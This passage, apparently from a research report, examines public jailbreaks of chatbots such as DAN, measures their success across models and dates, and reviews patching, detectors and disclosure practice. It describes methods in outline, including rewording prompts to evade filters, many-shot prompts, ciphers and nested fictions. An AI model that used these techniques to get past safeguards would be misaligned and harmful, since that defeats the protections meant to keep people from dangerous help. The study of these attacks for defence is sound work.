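| ChatGLM (Zhipu AI) | 59.7% | 68.1% | 97.3% |
| Dolly (Databricks) | 85.7% | 87.0% | 93.9% |
| Vicuna (LMSYS) | 47.7% | 65.6% | 95.0% |

People had written most of these prompts for ChatGPT, but the best ones worked on every model. Fixing public jailbreaks was therefore a problem for other developers as well as OpenAI. Dolly was the exception because it answered most questions anyway, so a jailbreak added almost nothing.

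The effect of jailbreaks varied widely by subject. On questions about illegal activity, they raised the attack success rate against GPT-3.5 from 5.3% to 51.7%, and the best prompt reached 100%. On political lobbying, they lowered it from 96.7% to 89.6%, because some prompts suited the subject so poorly that the model refused questions it would otherwise have answered. Lobbying still had the highest success rate of any subject across the six models, followed by legal advice and pornography, so a developer that ranked subjects by success rate would have started with lobbying.

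An attempt also counted as successful if the model answered the question, even if the answer was wrong. Some DAN prompts encouraged the model to make things up. Pero describes a later prompt by SessionGloomy that produced what looked like malicious code but was nonsense. The figures are better evidence that the safeguards failed than that the answers were dangerous.

Shen and colleagues suggest that the larger families spread because their prompts worked. On GPT-3.5, these popular prompts succeeded 68.5% of the time on average, compared with 64.4% for 129 prompts that the researchers picked at random from the smaller families. The popular prompts were more likely to be highly effective, with 27% succeeding more than 95% of the time, compared with 12% of the obscure ones. But popularity was a weak predictor of how well a typical prompt worked, and a developer that fixed only the famous prompts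 would have left many other effective ones usable.

Shen and colleagues found no statistically significant link between a jailbreak's length and its success, although jailbreaks were on average one and a half times as long as ordinary prompts. They were longest in the months when OpenAI updated ChatGPT, which suggests that their writers were adding text to get past new safeguards.

### OpenAI's updates and reworded prompts

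OpenAI kept dated snapshots of its models available, so Shen and colleagues could run the same prompts on three versions of GPT-3.5.

| GPT-3.5 in 2023 | 1 March | 13 June | 6 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 41.0% | 41.3% | 41.6% |
| Popular prompts, average | 68.5% | 67.1% | 10.3% |
| Popular prompts, best | 99.8% | 99.7% | 47.7% |
| Obscure prompts, average | 64.4% | 61.4% | 16.2% |
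| Obscure prompts, best | 100% | 100% | 86.7% |

These results are hard to reconcile with press reports from February that OpenAI was catching up with each DAN within days. If it was, the June version should have resisted the prompts much better than it did. One reason may be that Shen and colleagues tested the snapshots OpenAI offered to software developers, while Reddit users were on the ChatGPT website, which may have had its own filters. Many of the tested prompts were also newer than DAN 5.0. The February reports relied on a few attempts by journalists and on comments from users, who could easily mistake a chance failure for a patch.

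By November, prompts that had worked almost every time in June mostly failed, although the model answered plain questions as often as before. When the researchers combined the failed jailbreaks with harmless questions, such as simple sums, the model refused those too. They concluded that OpenAI had probably added an unannounced safeguard. Since the model refused even the sums, the safeguard seems to have recognised the jailbreak text itself, regardless of the question.

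If so, publicity may have helped OpenAI build it, since the forums and websites had supplied hundreds of examples. The success rate fell by 85% for popular prompts and by 75% for obscure ones. Three obscure prompts, two from Discord and one from FlowGPT, still worked more than 80% of the time. The small difference is consistent with OpenAI paying more attention to famous prompts, but it could also have arisen because the popular families contained many near-copies that one filter could catch together.

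The update shared the main weakness of a string block, since a few minutes of rewording could often defeat it. Shen and colleagues used automatic tools to paraphrase the popular prompts or add spelling mistakes, and the best of these methods raised the average success rate from 10.3% to 38.8%. That restored about half of what the prompts had lost since March. The success rate of the best single prompt rose from 47.7% to 85.7%. On average, it took fewer than ten rewordings to find one that beat the unaltered prompt.

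Shen and colleagues also found five prompts that worked more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the oldest of which had been online for over 240 days. The 240-day figure measures how long the text was available, though people have sometimes read it as eight months of exposure. A prompt can stay on a website long after it has stopped working. A prompt that was online by 1 March and still worked on the 13 June snapshot would be firmer evidence of a slow fix, covering a little over three months.

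The researchers reported their findings to OpenAI, Zhipu AI, Databricks, LMSYS and FlowGPT. By the time they submitted the paper, only LMSYS had acknowledged the findings, although FlowGPT's security team was looking into the jailbreaks on its site.

### Sharing, use and harm

Shen and colleagues call the prompts they collected "in-the-wild", meaning that real people had posted them online. In software security, "exploited in the wild" is a much stronger claim, because it means that real attackers have used the flaw. The study counts posts and accounts, but it doesn't record how many people copied a prompt, what they asked with it or what they did with the answer. A prompt posted once on a busy Discord server could have had thousands of users, and one posted on seven platforms might have been passed around mainly by collectors.

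Much of the use that journalists described was harmless. Albert jailbroke ChatGPT to get better imitations of Ernest Hemingway. Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wanted it to predict the winner of a basketball tournament. It chose a team after some persuasion, but the prediction was wrong. A 16-year-old in India told Pero that he wrote jailbreaks for fun. The security company Check Point found that criminals were also interested in ChatGPT, but counts of forum posts don't distinguish them from hobbyists.

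DAN was a very easy jailbreak to discover, but it is a poor example of a dangerous one. By spring 2023 anyone could find it in seconds, so exploitation was almost certain, counting minor uses such as making ChatGPT swear. Each use usually did very little harm. OpenAI still had reasons to fix it, because the same prompts could draw out answers about fraud or weapons, but the number of people sharing the prompts was weak evidence of how many used them for that purpose.

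### The forums and DAN-style prompts by 2026

r/ChatGPTJailbreak grew from about 13,500 members in 2023 to more than 229,000 before Reddit banned it on 18 December 2025. Members got no warning, according to PiunikaWeb (2025), and many moved to Discord. The notice on the closed forum cited a rule against interfering with the normal use of Reddit.

WIRED contacted Reddit about users of the forum who were exchanging ways to make Google's Gemini undress women in photographs. The Star (2025) reports that one user posted a picture of a woman in a sari and asked others to put her in a bikini, and somebody did. Reddit removed the request and the image after WIRED's enquiry. It is less certain that the enquiry caused Reddit's ban. According to WIRED, as quoted in Briefly's *Google's and OpenAI's Chatbots Can Strip Women in Photos Down to Bikinis*, the ban was based on the rule against breaking the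 site, while Reddit's spokesperson cited its separate prohibition on intimate images made without consent.

The images had a real victim, unlike most DAN screenshots, and removing them was plainly right. But closing a forum doesn't repair the models its members were jailbreaking. It makes prompts harder to find for beginners and also for developers, especially if the most active authors continue in private Discord servers. X adopted a similar policy when it announced terms that would forbid jailbreaking from 15 January 2026, under which violators could lose their accounts.

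An unaltered DAN prompt from 2023 probably wouldn't work on a leading text model today. By that November, DAN already failed about nine times in ten on GPT-3.5, and developers have had three more years to train models and classifiers on it. Simple jailbreaks haven't disappeared, though. In July 2026, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* reported that researchers at the security company Mindgard had used a jailbreak with no explicit request to get such images from Grok, and that the same jailbreak had worked on ChatGPT. Public material also remains useful to more skilled attackers, since some of the successful attacks in FAR.AI's tests that month used parts from open forums.

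Attackers have had to develop more complicated methods against better-defended models. Older research had found that complicated jailbreaks often made a model perform worse. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), all at Anthropic, measured this loss in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They tried 28 jailbreaks on several Claude models and compared the models' scores on five benchmarks with and without them. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its performance, but Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% at its highest setting. The strongest jailbreak they tested got past the classifiers almost every time and barely reduced the models' performance.

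In 2023, SessionGloomy told Pero that the risks of jailbreaking ChatGPT were manageable for the time being, and that the real danger would come when somebody jailbroke GPT-5 or a later model. Even if most users still wanted only profanity, a prompt that spread as widely as DAN would now give them a far more capable assistant.

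## How fast viral prompts were patched and how long the patches held

Developers rarely announce that they have fixed a jailbreak, so few records show how long a viral prompt kept working. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that companies set their own timelines for updating safeguards, and they want an independent body to publish how long fixes take for each model. For now, the evidence is users' reports, a few public removals, and tests in which researchers ran the same prompts on versions of a model from different dates.

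### Dated cases since 2023

The shortest times come from users and journalists, whose unconfirmed reports in February 2023 suggested that DAN 5.0 had lasted about three days.

*Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) found that older versions of DAN worked less often than newer ones, and attributed this to OpenAI banning patterns it had come to recognise. The newest version worked in all 200 attempts. OpenAI may well have been patching each version in turn, but the results would be the same if people were getting better at writing DAN prompts. Distinguishing between these explanations requires testing the same prompt on versions of the model from different dates.

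In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou tested AIM, a role-play prompt that had the most votes on the website Jailbreak Chat, on the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models. They combined it with 100 sensitive questions that a model shouldn't answer directly and labelled the responses by hand.

| Share of questions answered | March 2023 | June 2023 |
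|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain question | 21% | 5% |
| GPT-4, with AIM | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5, plain question | 2% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5, with AIM | 100% | 96% |

After three months, the site's most popular jailbreak still worked almost every time on GPT-3.5. It worked much less often on GPT-4, although that model was still six times as likely to answer with the jailbreak as without it. OpenAI ran both models and the prompt was the same, so publicity alone can't explain why only GPT-4 improved. Chen and colleagues thought OpenAI had probably given GPT-4 a stronger safety layer.

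GPT-4's improvement may not have come from a patch for AIM. Over the same three months, the model became much worse at following harmless instructions. Its compliance with a simple formatting rule fell from 99.5% in March to 0.5% in June. A role-play jailbreak is a set of instructions, so a model that follows instructions less closely might resist it by accident. GPT-4 also answered only 22.1% of the questions in an opinion survey, down from 97.6%. If a safety update caused that drop, it had a large side effect, but the study can't show the cause.

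Two studies extended the record for GPT-3.5 to November 2023, with different results. The popular prompts that Shen and colleagues tested worked about as well in June as in March, then lost their effectiveness on the November version. *All in How You Ask for It* (2024) tested hand-written jailbreaks on the same three versions and found a smaller decline in their success rate, from 77.2% in March to 66.1% in June and 51.3% in November. The studies used different prompts and tests of success, which probably explains much of the gap. In both studies, well-known prompts kept most of their effectiveness until at least June, so they lasted for months on the versions OpenAI offered to software developers.

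The removal of a shared jailbreak is easier to date than a change to a model. In May 2024 OpenAI took down a "jailbroken" custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that a user had set up and shared. This cut off everyone using the shared version, but it didn't change the underlying model, so the removal date doesn't show when the prompt inside stopped working.

Some public jailbreaks still work on newer models than the ones they were written for. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DeepSeek also lets people download its models and run them on their own computers, and a later fix won't reach those copies unless their owners install it.

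Private reports can leave no patch date either. Barton-Cooper sent xAI evidence of a universal jailbreak in October 2025 and received only an automated reply, so he could not tell whether anyone was working on a fix.

### Why a patch for one prompt misses its variants

A filter built from one famous prompt mostly picks up its wording, not the trick behind it, so a reworded version may get through.

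In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested leading models for FAR.AI. They expected exact copies of well-known prompts to work poorly because developers patch those, so they wrote new prompts based on the same ideas. They didn't test this expectation by running the originals for comparison. They also combined techniques, which makes it impractical to block prompts one at a time. Each optional addition to a prompt doubles the number of possible prompts, and their 67 techniques allowed more than 100 million valid combinations.

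A developer can do better by treating the famous prompt as one example of a family of attacks. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) measured how much a defence could learn from very few examples. They tested six known jailbreak strategies on three models, including GPT-4o, each with a classifier that checked prompts before the model answered. They gave the defence a handful of successful attacks from each strategy, sometimes only one. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations per strategy, aimed at other harmful requests, and the researchers trained the defence on these and ordinary harmless prompts.

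The researchers tested the retrained classifier on fresh attacks of the same six kinds and on altered versions that were not in its training data, such as the same strategy with an extra disguise. After training on one example of each strategy, the classifier cut the attack success rate by 99.6% (more than 240-fold) on the familiar kinds and by 93.6% (more than 15-fold) on the altered versions.

Peng and colleagues also tried a filter of text patterns that a language model wrote and refined. With one example per strategy, the filter cut the success rate of familiar attacks more than 15-fold, but it lost far more of its effect than the classifier did when the attacks were altered. A developer that tested such a filter only against the publicized prompt would wrongly conclude that it had solved the problem.

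Much of the classifier's success came from the imitations. When the researchers trained it only on the observed examples, repeated many times, attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average across the familiar and altered sets. With the full 1,000 imitations, they succeeded about 1.3% of the time. Using a more capable model to write the imitations helped less. The success rate was about 40% lower with the strongest model than with the weakest.

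Anthropic's 2025 procedure for updating its classifiers uses the same idea, and Anthropic's test of it found about a 21-fold reduction. That is much closer to Peng and colleagues' result for altered attacks than to their result for familiar ones, as expected when people keep changing their methods.

Google has said that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", but Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can already block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The experiment by Peng and colleagues supports this reply for known strategies. However, they did not adapt the altered attacks to the new defence, whereas a real attacker can keep trying until something works. The researchers acknowledge that people who knew how the defence learned might design attacks around it.

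The experiment also begins after the developer has noticed the jailbreak. Noticing a viral prompt is easy because the people sharing it supply the first example and often several variants. A quick patch only prevents harm that takes time to carry out, and Peng and colleagues warn against relying on rapid response where one answer could directly cause serious damage.

### How long a detector lasts without updates

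Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, asked how quickly a jailbreak detector goes out of date as people move on to new prompts. Companies keep the best evidence, users' messages to chatbots, private, so the researchers estimated daily jailbreak use from votes on Jailbreak Chat. They used 188 archived copies of the site from February to December 2023, which contained 76 suitable jailbreaks.

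Their model has two kinds of user. Novices want anything that works and tend to find whatever is already popular, so their chance of choosing a jailbreak is proportional to its net votes (upvotes minus downvotes). Experienced users follow what is new, so their chance of choosing it is proportional to how fast its net votes are rising. If $v_i$ is the net vote for jailbreak $i$, the two probabilities are

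$$P_{\text{novice}}(i)=\frac{v_i}{\sum_j v_j}\qquad\qquad P_{\text{experienced}}(i)=\frac{dv_i/dt}{\sum_j dv_j/dt}$$

where negative values count as zero. Suppose the site lists only two jailbreaks. The old favourite has 900 net votes and gains 5 a day, while the newcomer has 100 and gains 45 a day. A novice picks the old favourite 90% of the time and an experienced user picks it 10% of the time. The researchers assumed equal numbers of each kind of user, so each jailbreak would make up half of that day's sample.

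They drew ten jailbreaks a day in this way, about 3,000 in all, and attached a different harmful request to each. They then added 900 jailbreaks from Shen and colleagues' collection, whose labels they had checked by hand, and 19,650 harmless requests from real chatbot users.

Votes are an imperfect measure of use. Someone who voted for a prompt in March may not withdraw the vote when the prompt stops working in June, and the site listed the most popular prompts first, which would have brought them more votes. Piet and colleagues also counted each prompt's life from the day it got the most votes, so their data leave out any use before it went viral. Their simulation is a reasonable guess at which prompts people were copying, but it can't show how many people copied them.

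A detector trained on the first month of data and never updated got steadily worse. With its threshold set to flag one harmless request in 1,000, it missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Even a 5.5% miss rate can matter, because thousands of people may be using a single missed prompt.

Retraining the detector every week cut its miss rate over the whole period from about 4% to 0.3%. This needed no new human labels, because the researchers trained each new version on the previous version's classifications of that week's prompts. The detector did as well as one trained on correct labels throughout.

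That shortcut depended on having enough human-labelled data at the start. When the researchers gave the detector one week of such data instead of a month, and allowed three false alarms per 1,000 harmless requests, it missed 2.7% of jailbreaks with weekly retraining. With monthly retraining it missed 4.4%, hardly better than the 4.5% with no retraining.

The retrained detector also depended on jailbreaks changing slowly. Most new prompts in 2023 were similar enough to older ones for the previous week's detector to recognise them. When Piet and colleagues tested two kinds of computer-generated attack that were absent from the data, the retrained detector caught only 10% and 14% of those that produced a harmful answer. A separate system caught 51% and 79%. It took any suspicious prompt that had produced a harmful answer, swapped in other harmful questions, and checked whether the model answered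 those too. This takes more computing than reading the prompt, but it can detect a jailbreak whose wording is unlike earlier ones.

The study covers only single-message jailbreaks from a year when most were variations on role-play. For prompts like DAN, regular updates would probably have kept a patch working for as long as that family of prompts was in use. But a developer that trains only on popular prompts may be slow to notice an unfamiliar technique.

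### The cost in refused harmless requests

A patch for a whole family of jailbreaks has to block prompts that nobody has written yet, so it will also block some harmless prompts that look similar. Every defence that Peng and colleagues tried increased refusals of harmless requests. The retrained classifier increased them least and also gave the best protection.

The classifier would probably flag more harmless requests in real use than that experiment suggests. The researchers trained and tested it on harmless prompts from the same collection, and they acknowledge that this may have made it look more accurate than it is. Filters had also removed inappropriate content from the collection, so it contained few harmless requests close to the forbidden subject. Anthropic's 2025 classifier update made things worse for requests of that kind, and so did its fix for Claude Fable 5, which flagged more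 routine coding.

Developers can catch more jailbreaks by lowering the threshold at which the detector blocks a request or by retraining the detector, and Piet and colleagues' results let us compare the two. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests a day, 1,000 of them jailbreaks. Those two numbers are invented, but the error rates below come from the study.

| Share of harmless requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked per day | Jailbreaks missed, no retraining | Jailbreaks missed, weekly retraining |
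|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 | 42 | 3 |
| 1% | 9,990 | 20 | 2 |

Without retraining, the lower threshold stops 22 more jailbreaks a day and blocks 8,991 more harmless requests, or about 409 for each extra jailbreak stopped. Weekly retraining at the stricter setting stops 39 more jailbreaks and blocks no additional harmless requests. Retraining is clearly better, but it requires a working process for collecting examples and testing new versions. A company without that process can still lower the threshold within minutes when a jailbreak is publicized, but it will block more harmless requests from ordinary users.

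### Four developers in July 2026

FAR.AI has tested how well leading models now resist the techniques behind public jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues took most of their 67 techniques from papers, code repositories, forums and chat servers, and developed a few themselves. They generated 1,000 random combinations of these techniques, and an experienced red-teamer designed another 500. They tried all 1,500 on each developer's flagship model.

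The requests concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats, with 72 requests in each of the five domains. To save money, the researchers first tried each combination on eight requests per domain, then tried the more successful combinations on 24 others, and ran only those that did well in both rounds on all 72.

| Model (developer) | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
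|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI, formerly xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The counts for the two weaker models are probably too low. When the team checked its automatic grader against human labels on 600 responses, the grader missed 23.6% of the real successes and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. The costs assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than as actual prices.

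SpaceXAI had the worst result, with 77% of the expert's combinations working as universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5. In biology, ten expert-designed jailbreaks had worked on its previous model, Grok 4.3, but none worked on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, the newer model had about as many universal jailbreaks as before, or more. SpaceXAI may have concentrated on biology, or some other change may have helped there.

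Forty-six percent of the expert's combinations worked against Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The random and expert searches found the same weak subjects in both Grok and Gemini, but the expert exploited them more often. That suggests broad gaps in the safeguards, which a patch for any one prompt would barely affect.

The test found no universal jailbreaks in Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models or in their previous ones, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Timm and colleagues credit more than a year of work on several layers of defence, which Anthropic introduced in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. This fits the evidence from Piet and colleagues that steady upkeep matters more than any single fix, although FAR.AI didn't test which layers were responsible.

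The team rewrote the public techniques, so its results don't show whether SpaceXAI and Google had blocked the original viral prompts. Both companies could have patched every well-known jailbreak and still failed the team's tests.

FAR.AI turned the test into a proposed rule, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under it, developers should use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards so that no known or easily found version of these jailbreaks can reliably obtain practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI argues that failing is inexcusable because competitors already use defences that work and have described them publicly, though passing doesn't prove that a model is secure. In effect, the standard prioritises easily found jailbreaks in the most dangerous subjects, whether or not they are in the news. FAR.AI has some stake in this because it also tests models for developers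 before release.

The test left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies. *proprietary problems*, a study by Cisco, which sells security products, found that these can succeed at very different rates from single prompts. Against Claude Opus 4.5, 2.19% of single prompts succeeded, compared with 11.16% of attacks that continued over several messages. For GPT-5.4, the rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68%. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro went from about 18% to 73%, and Grok 4.1 Fast reached 88% with its reasoning mode off. Turning that mode on roughly halved Grok's rate. Amazon's Nova models resisted the longer attacks better than single prompts, so neither kind of test can replace the other.

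Better defences have slowed attackers. In the FAR.AI talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, though his team still broke every system it tried. Newer models have since replaced most of those that FAR.AI and Cisco tested. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes tests by the safety company Gray Swan that include GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, and reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse still weaken under sustained pressure.

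## Published research attacks and advance notice to developers, 2023 to 2026

Researchers who find a jailbreak often warn the developer before publishing it, unlike the people who posted DAN prompts on Reddit. As with software flaws, the warning gives the developer time to prepare a fix and a reason to do it quickly, because the jailbreak will soon be public.

### Three attacks from 2023 and 2024

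On 27 July 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. The paper describes a program that generates strings of characters which, when added to a harmful request, make a chatbot answer it. The researchers developed the strings on openly available models and found that they also worked on ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard.

Cade Metz (2023) reported in the *New York Times* that the researchers had told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about the attack earlier in the week of publication. All three companies said they were working on their defences, but none announced a fix. On the day of publication, the programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that one of the published strings had worked when he tried it on ChatGPT.

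Zou and colleagues held some strings back but published their method and code. They argued that any dedicated team could have found the technique, and that theirs would add little harm for the time being because many hand-written jailbreaks were already circulating. They expected some of the exact strings they published to stop working eventually. Blocking those strings would have been an easy fix to show off, because journalists and readers would try them, but it would hardly have slowed down an attacker who had the code. Zico Kolter, one of the researchers, told Cade Metz that anyone could quickly create as many of these attacks as they wanted.

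Developers have since made attacks of this type much less effective. *Into the Gray Zone* (2026) found that a later string-generating method succeeded less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.2 and the Claude 4.5 models. The paper's own new attack succeeded at least 93% of the time on every model tested. Researchers promoting a new attack have some incentive to make older ones look weak, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

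Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* describes a jailbreak that fills a long prompt with invented conversations in which an AI assistant answers harmful questions. The attack became practical as developers lengthened the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Anthropic confidentially briefed academics and competing AI companies before publishing on 2 April 2024, but did not say how far in advance.

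Anthropic gave four reasons for publishing. The jailbreak was hard to fix, and Anthropic wanted other researchers to help. It hoped to encourage AI companies and researchers to share such findings openly. The attack was so simple that someone else would probably discover it soon, if they hadn't already. Finally, Anthropic did not think current models posed catastrophic risks, and it wanted to deal with jailbreaks before future models did. The last argument would be harder to make today, because by 2025 the threat Anthropic ranked highest was a universal jailbreak that anyone could find with an internet search.

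Anthropic had put some defences in place by the time it published. Training the model to refuse such prompts only meant that an attacker needed more examples to jailbreak it. Checking and modifying prompts before passing them to the model worked better, in one case cutting the attack success rate from 61% to 2%. Anthropic did not report what the other companies had fixed.

The mathematics of the attack explains why the training was only a delay. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, found that its effectiveness follows a power law. In simplified form,

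$$L(n)=Cn^{-\alpha}$$

where *n* is the number of examples in the prompt, *L* measures the model's resistance, *C* is its resistance when there is only one example, and *α* sets how quickly more examples wear it down. Suppose, with invented figures, that *α* is 0.5 and the model gives in once its resistance has fallen to a tenth of the original *C*. The attacker needs 100 examples. Training that doubles *C* raises that to 400, which may still fit in a long prompt, but training that halves *α* instead raises it to 10,000.

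The earlier training had changed only *C*. A year later, *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reported that training on examples of the attack could also substantially reduce *α*. The researchers combined this training with a filter that removes fake chat labels from the user's text, and the model's ordinary performance did not decline.

At least one later model resists the plain form of the attack. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) found that harmful questions and answers placed directly in the prompt never worked on GPT-5.4, but the same content in a different format worked 58% of the time. The researchers copied the format of an older attack that used about ten examples, so the result is only indirect evidence about prompts with hundreds. Still, it suggests that OpenAI had addressed the published version more thoroughly than the underlying weakness.

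Microsoft was also both the finder and a vendor when it disclosed Skeleton Key, a jailbreak that persuades a model to answer forbidden requests with a warning instead of refusing them. Microsoft's *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique* reports that the jailbreak worked on seven models from Meta, Google, OpenAI, Mistral, Anthropic and Cohere in tests from April to May 2024. Microsoft told the affected companies before publishing the details that June, a date that Security Boulevard's *Skeleton Key the Latest Jailbreak Threat to AI Models* (2024) confirms. The companies had at most about three months' notice, and perhaps much less.

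By then Microsoft had updated its Copilot assistants and added a filter for customers of its Azure cloud service. It didn't say whether the other six companies had fixed anything. Microsoft also published an example of the prompt and added the jailbreak to PyRIT, its red-teaming tool, which made it easier for developers to test their models and for anyone else to try the attack. A company that finds a jailbreak can wait to publish it until its own products are ready, which leaves its competitors working to a deadline they didn't choose.

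### CERT/CC's jailbreak notes

Independent researchers may struggle to notify developers at all. In November 2024, Dave Kuszmar discovered Time Bandit, a jailbreak that confuses ChatGPT about which period of history it is in. SC Media reports that he tried unsuccessfully to contact OpenAI directly before turning to CERT/CC. Heise online reports that OpenAI had referred him to Bugcrowd, an outside platform for reporting security flaws.

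According to *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December 2024. CERT/CC published the note 45 days later, on 30 January 2025, in line with the deadline it has used for software since 2000. It wrote that OpenAI had mitigated the problem but did not say how. In CERT/CC's own tests, the defence was partial and its effect unclear, because several times in a row ChatGPT removed the prompt for violating its usage policies but still answered it.

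On 25 April CERT/CC published a second note, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). Kuszmar had reported Inception, which nests one fictional scenario inside another and affected eight services. Jacob Liddle had reported a jailbreak that starts by asking the model how it should not reply; it affected seven of those services. Almost exactly the same wording worked on each service. The developers got very different amounts of notice before publication.

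| Developer | Date notified (2025) | Days of notice | Statement printed in the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral, OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | None |
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Yes, dated 27 March |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | None |
| X (for Grok) | 8 April | 17 | None |

DeepSeek replied that this was a traditional jailbreak, not a flaw in its system's architecture, and promised to keep improving its defences. CERT/CC recorded the company as "not affected" by Inception, although the same note lists DeepSeek among the affected services. CERT/CC also said that various vendors had provided statements and changed their services, but it didn't name them. Although the note is good evidence of who was warned and when, it is therefore poor evidence of who fixed what.

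CERT/CC considered both jailbreaks low severity on their own, but thought an attack was more likely because they worked on so many systems. A developer that ranked reports only by severity could reasonably have left them until later, but the approaching publication date gave it a reason to deal with them sooner.

### Uneven notice since 2025

Academic researchers still follow no common rule on disclosure. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) found that some release their code openly while others observe an embargo, and recommended a more uniform norm.

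Disclosure to developers sometimes moves quickly. *No, of Course I Can!* (2025) describes a way to remove a model's safeguards by training it further on harmless data. The researchers told OpenAI on 17 January 2025, filed a formal report six days later and received a bounty on 21 February. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave them permission to publish, but the statements the companies endorsed confirm only that they understood the problem, not that they had solved it.

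Other researchers have had to work out whom to notify. Since 2023 researchers have published encoding attacks, which disguise a harmful request in a cipher or another form that the model can decode. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a new one that worked on GPT-5.5. The researchers wrote to Anthropic's user-safety address in April 2026 and again on 20 May, and contacted individual employees whose addresses they found on research papers. They reported the attack to OpenAI on 20 May, and its support staff thanked them and passed the report on. They also reported it to Google twice in one day, using the reporting function inside Gemini.

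The paper appeared that September, about four months after the May reports. Its claim that the attack was the first to use ciphers against commercial models seems too broad, because Microsoft had already mentioned encodings as a feature of other jailbreaks in 2024. Developers therefore had years to address the general idea, but a version of it still worked on a leading model.

*Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* came out in June 2026 along with a database of prompt templates. Its researchers had sent technical reports to OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic on 21 January, and the disclosure process was still going on when they submitted the paper. Five months' notice would be generous for most software flaws, but an attacker could still benefit if any of the four companies had not finished its fix.

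The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, released less detail about its attack. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for text that gets harmful requests past a classifier. The researchers told Anthropic and OpenAI about the attack at least six weeks before publishing in February 2026, and both companies reproduced it. The paper explains the general method but leaves out some technical details and the hand-written jailbreaks that the researchers used alongside it.

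Three months later, Zhu and colleagues, all at Anthropic, still called the attack by Davies and colleagues the strongest jailbreak against deployed classifiers. Six weeks' notice had evidently not led to a complete fix, and Davies and colleagues hadn't expected one, because the attack exploits basic properties of machine-learning defences. But they had used accounts that were exempt from bans, and beating Anthropic's classifiers took about 660,000 queries, many of which were flagged. They recommended that developers look for suspicious patterns across many requests. Such monitoring could stop most real attackers even if the classifier still failed in a laboratory test.

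### Why a software embargo fits jailbreaks badly

A software embargo normally ends when the vendor has a patch for its users to install. It is harder to say when a developer has finished fixing a jailbreak, because the same prompt can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

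$$1-(1-p)^k$$

In Anthropic's best case, defenses against many-shot jailbreaking cut the attack success rate to 2%. At that rate, someone who tries 50 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once if the attempts are independent. They often aren't, and the developer may suspend the account long before the fiftieth attempt, so the true chance could be much lower. The developer and the finder may still disagree about whether 2% counts as fixed, and an embargo that lasts until the fix is complete might never end.

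One technique can also affect many companies. If each of the eight services in the Inception case had an 80% chance of fixing the jailbreak before the deadline, independently of the others, the chance that all eight would be ready is 0.8^8, or about 17%. Publishing on time would probably expose at least one service, while waiting for the slowest company would keep everyone else uninformed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that the secrecy terms of bug bounties may not allow a finder to warn other developers, so some companies might not hear about the problem at all.

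One of the main reasons to publish a software flaw, such as one in a web browser, is to tell users that they need to install an update. This reason doesn't apply to chatbot jailbreaks because users have nothing to install, although a business that has built a product on the model may be able to add its own filter.

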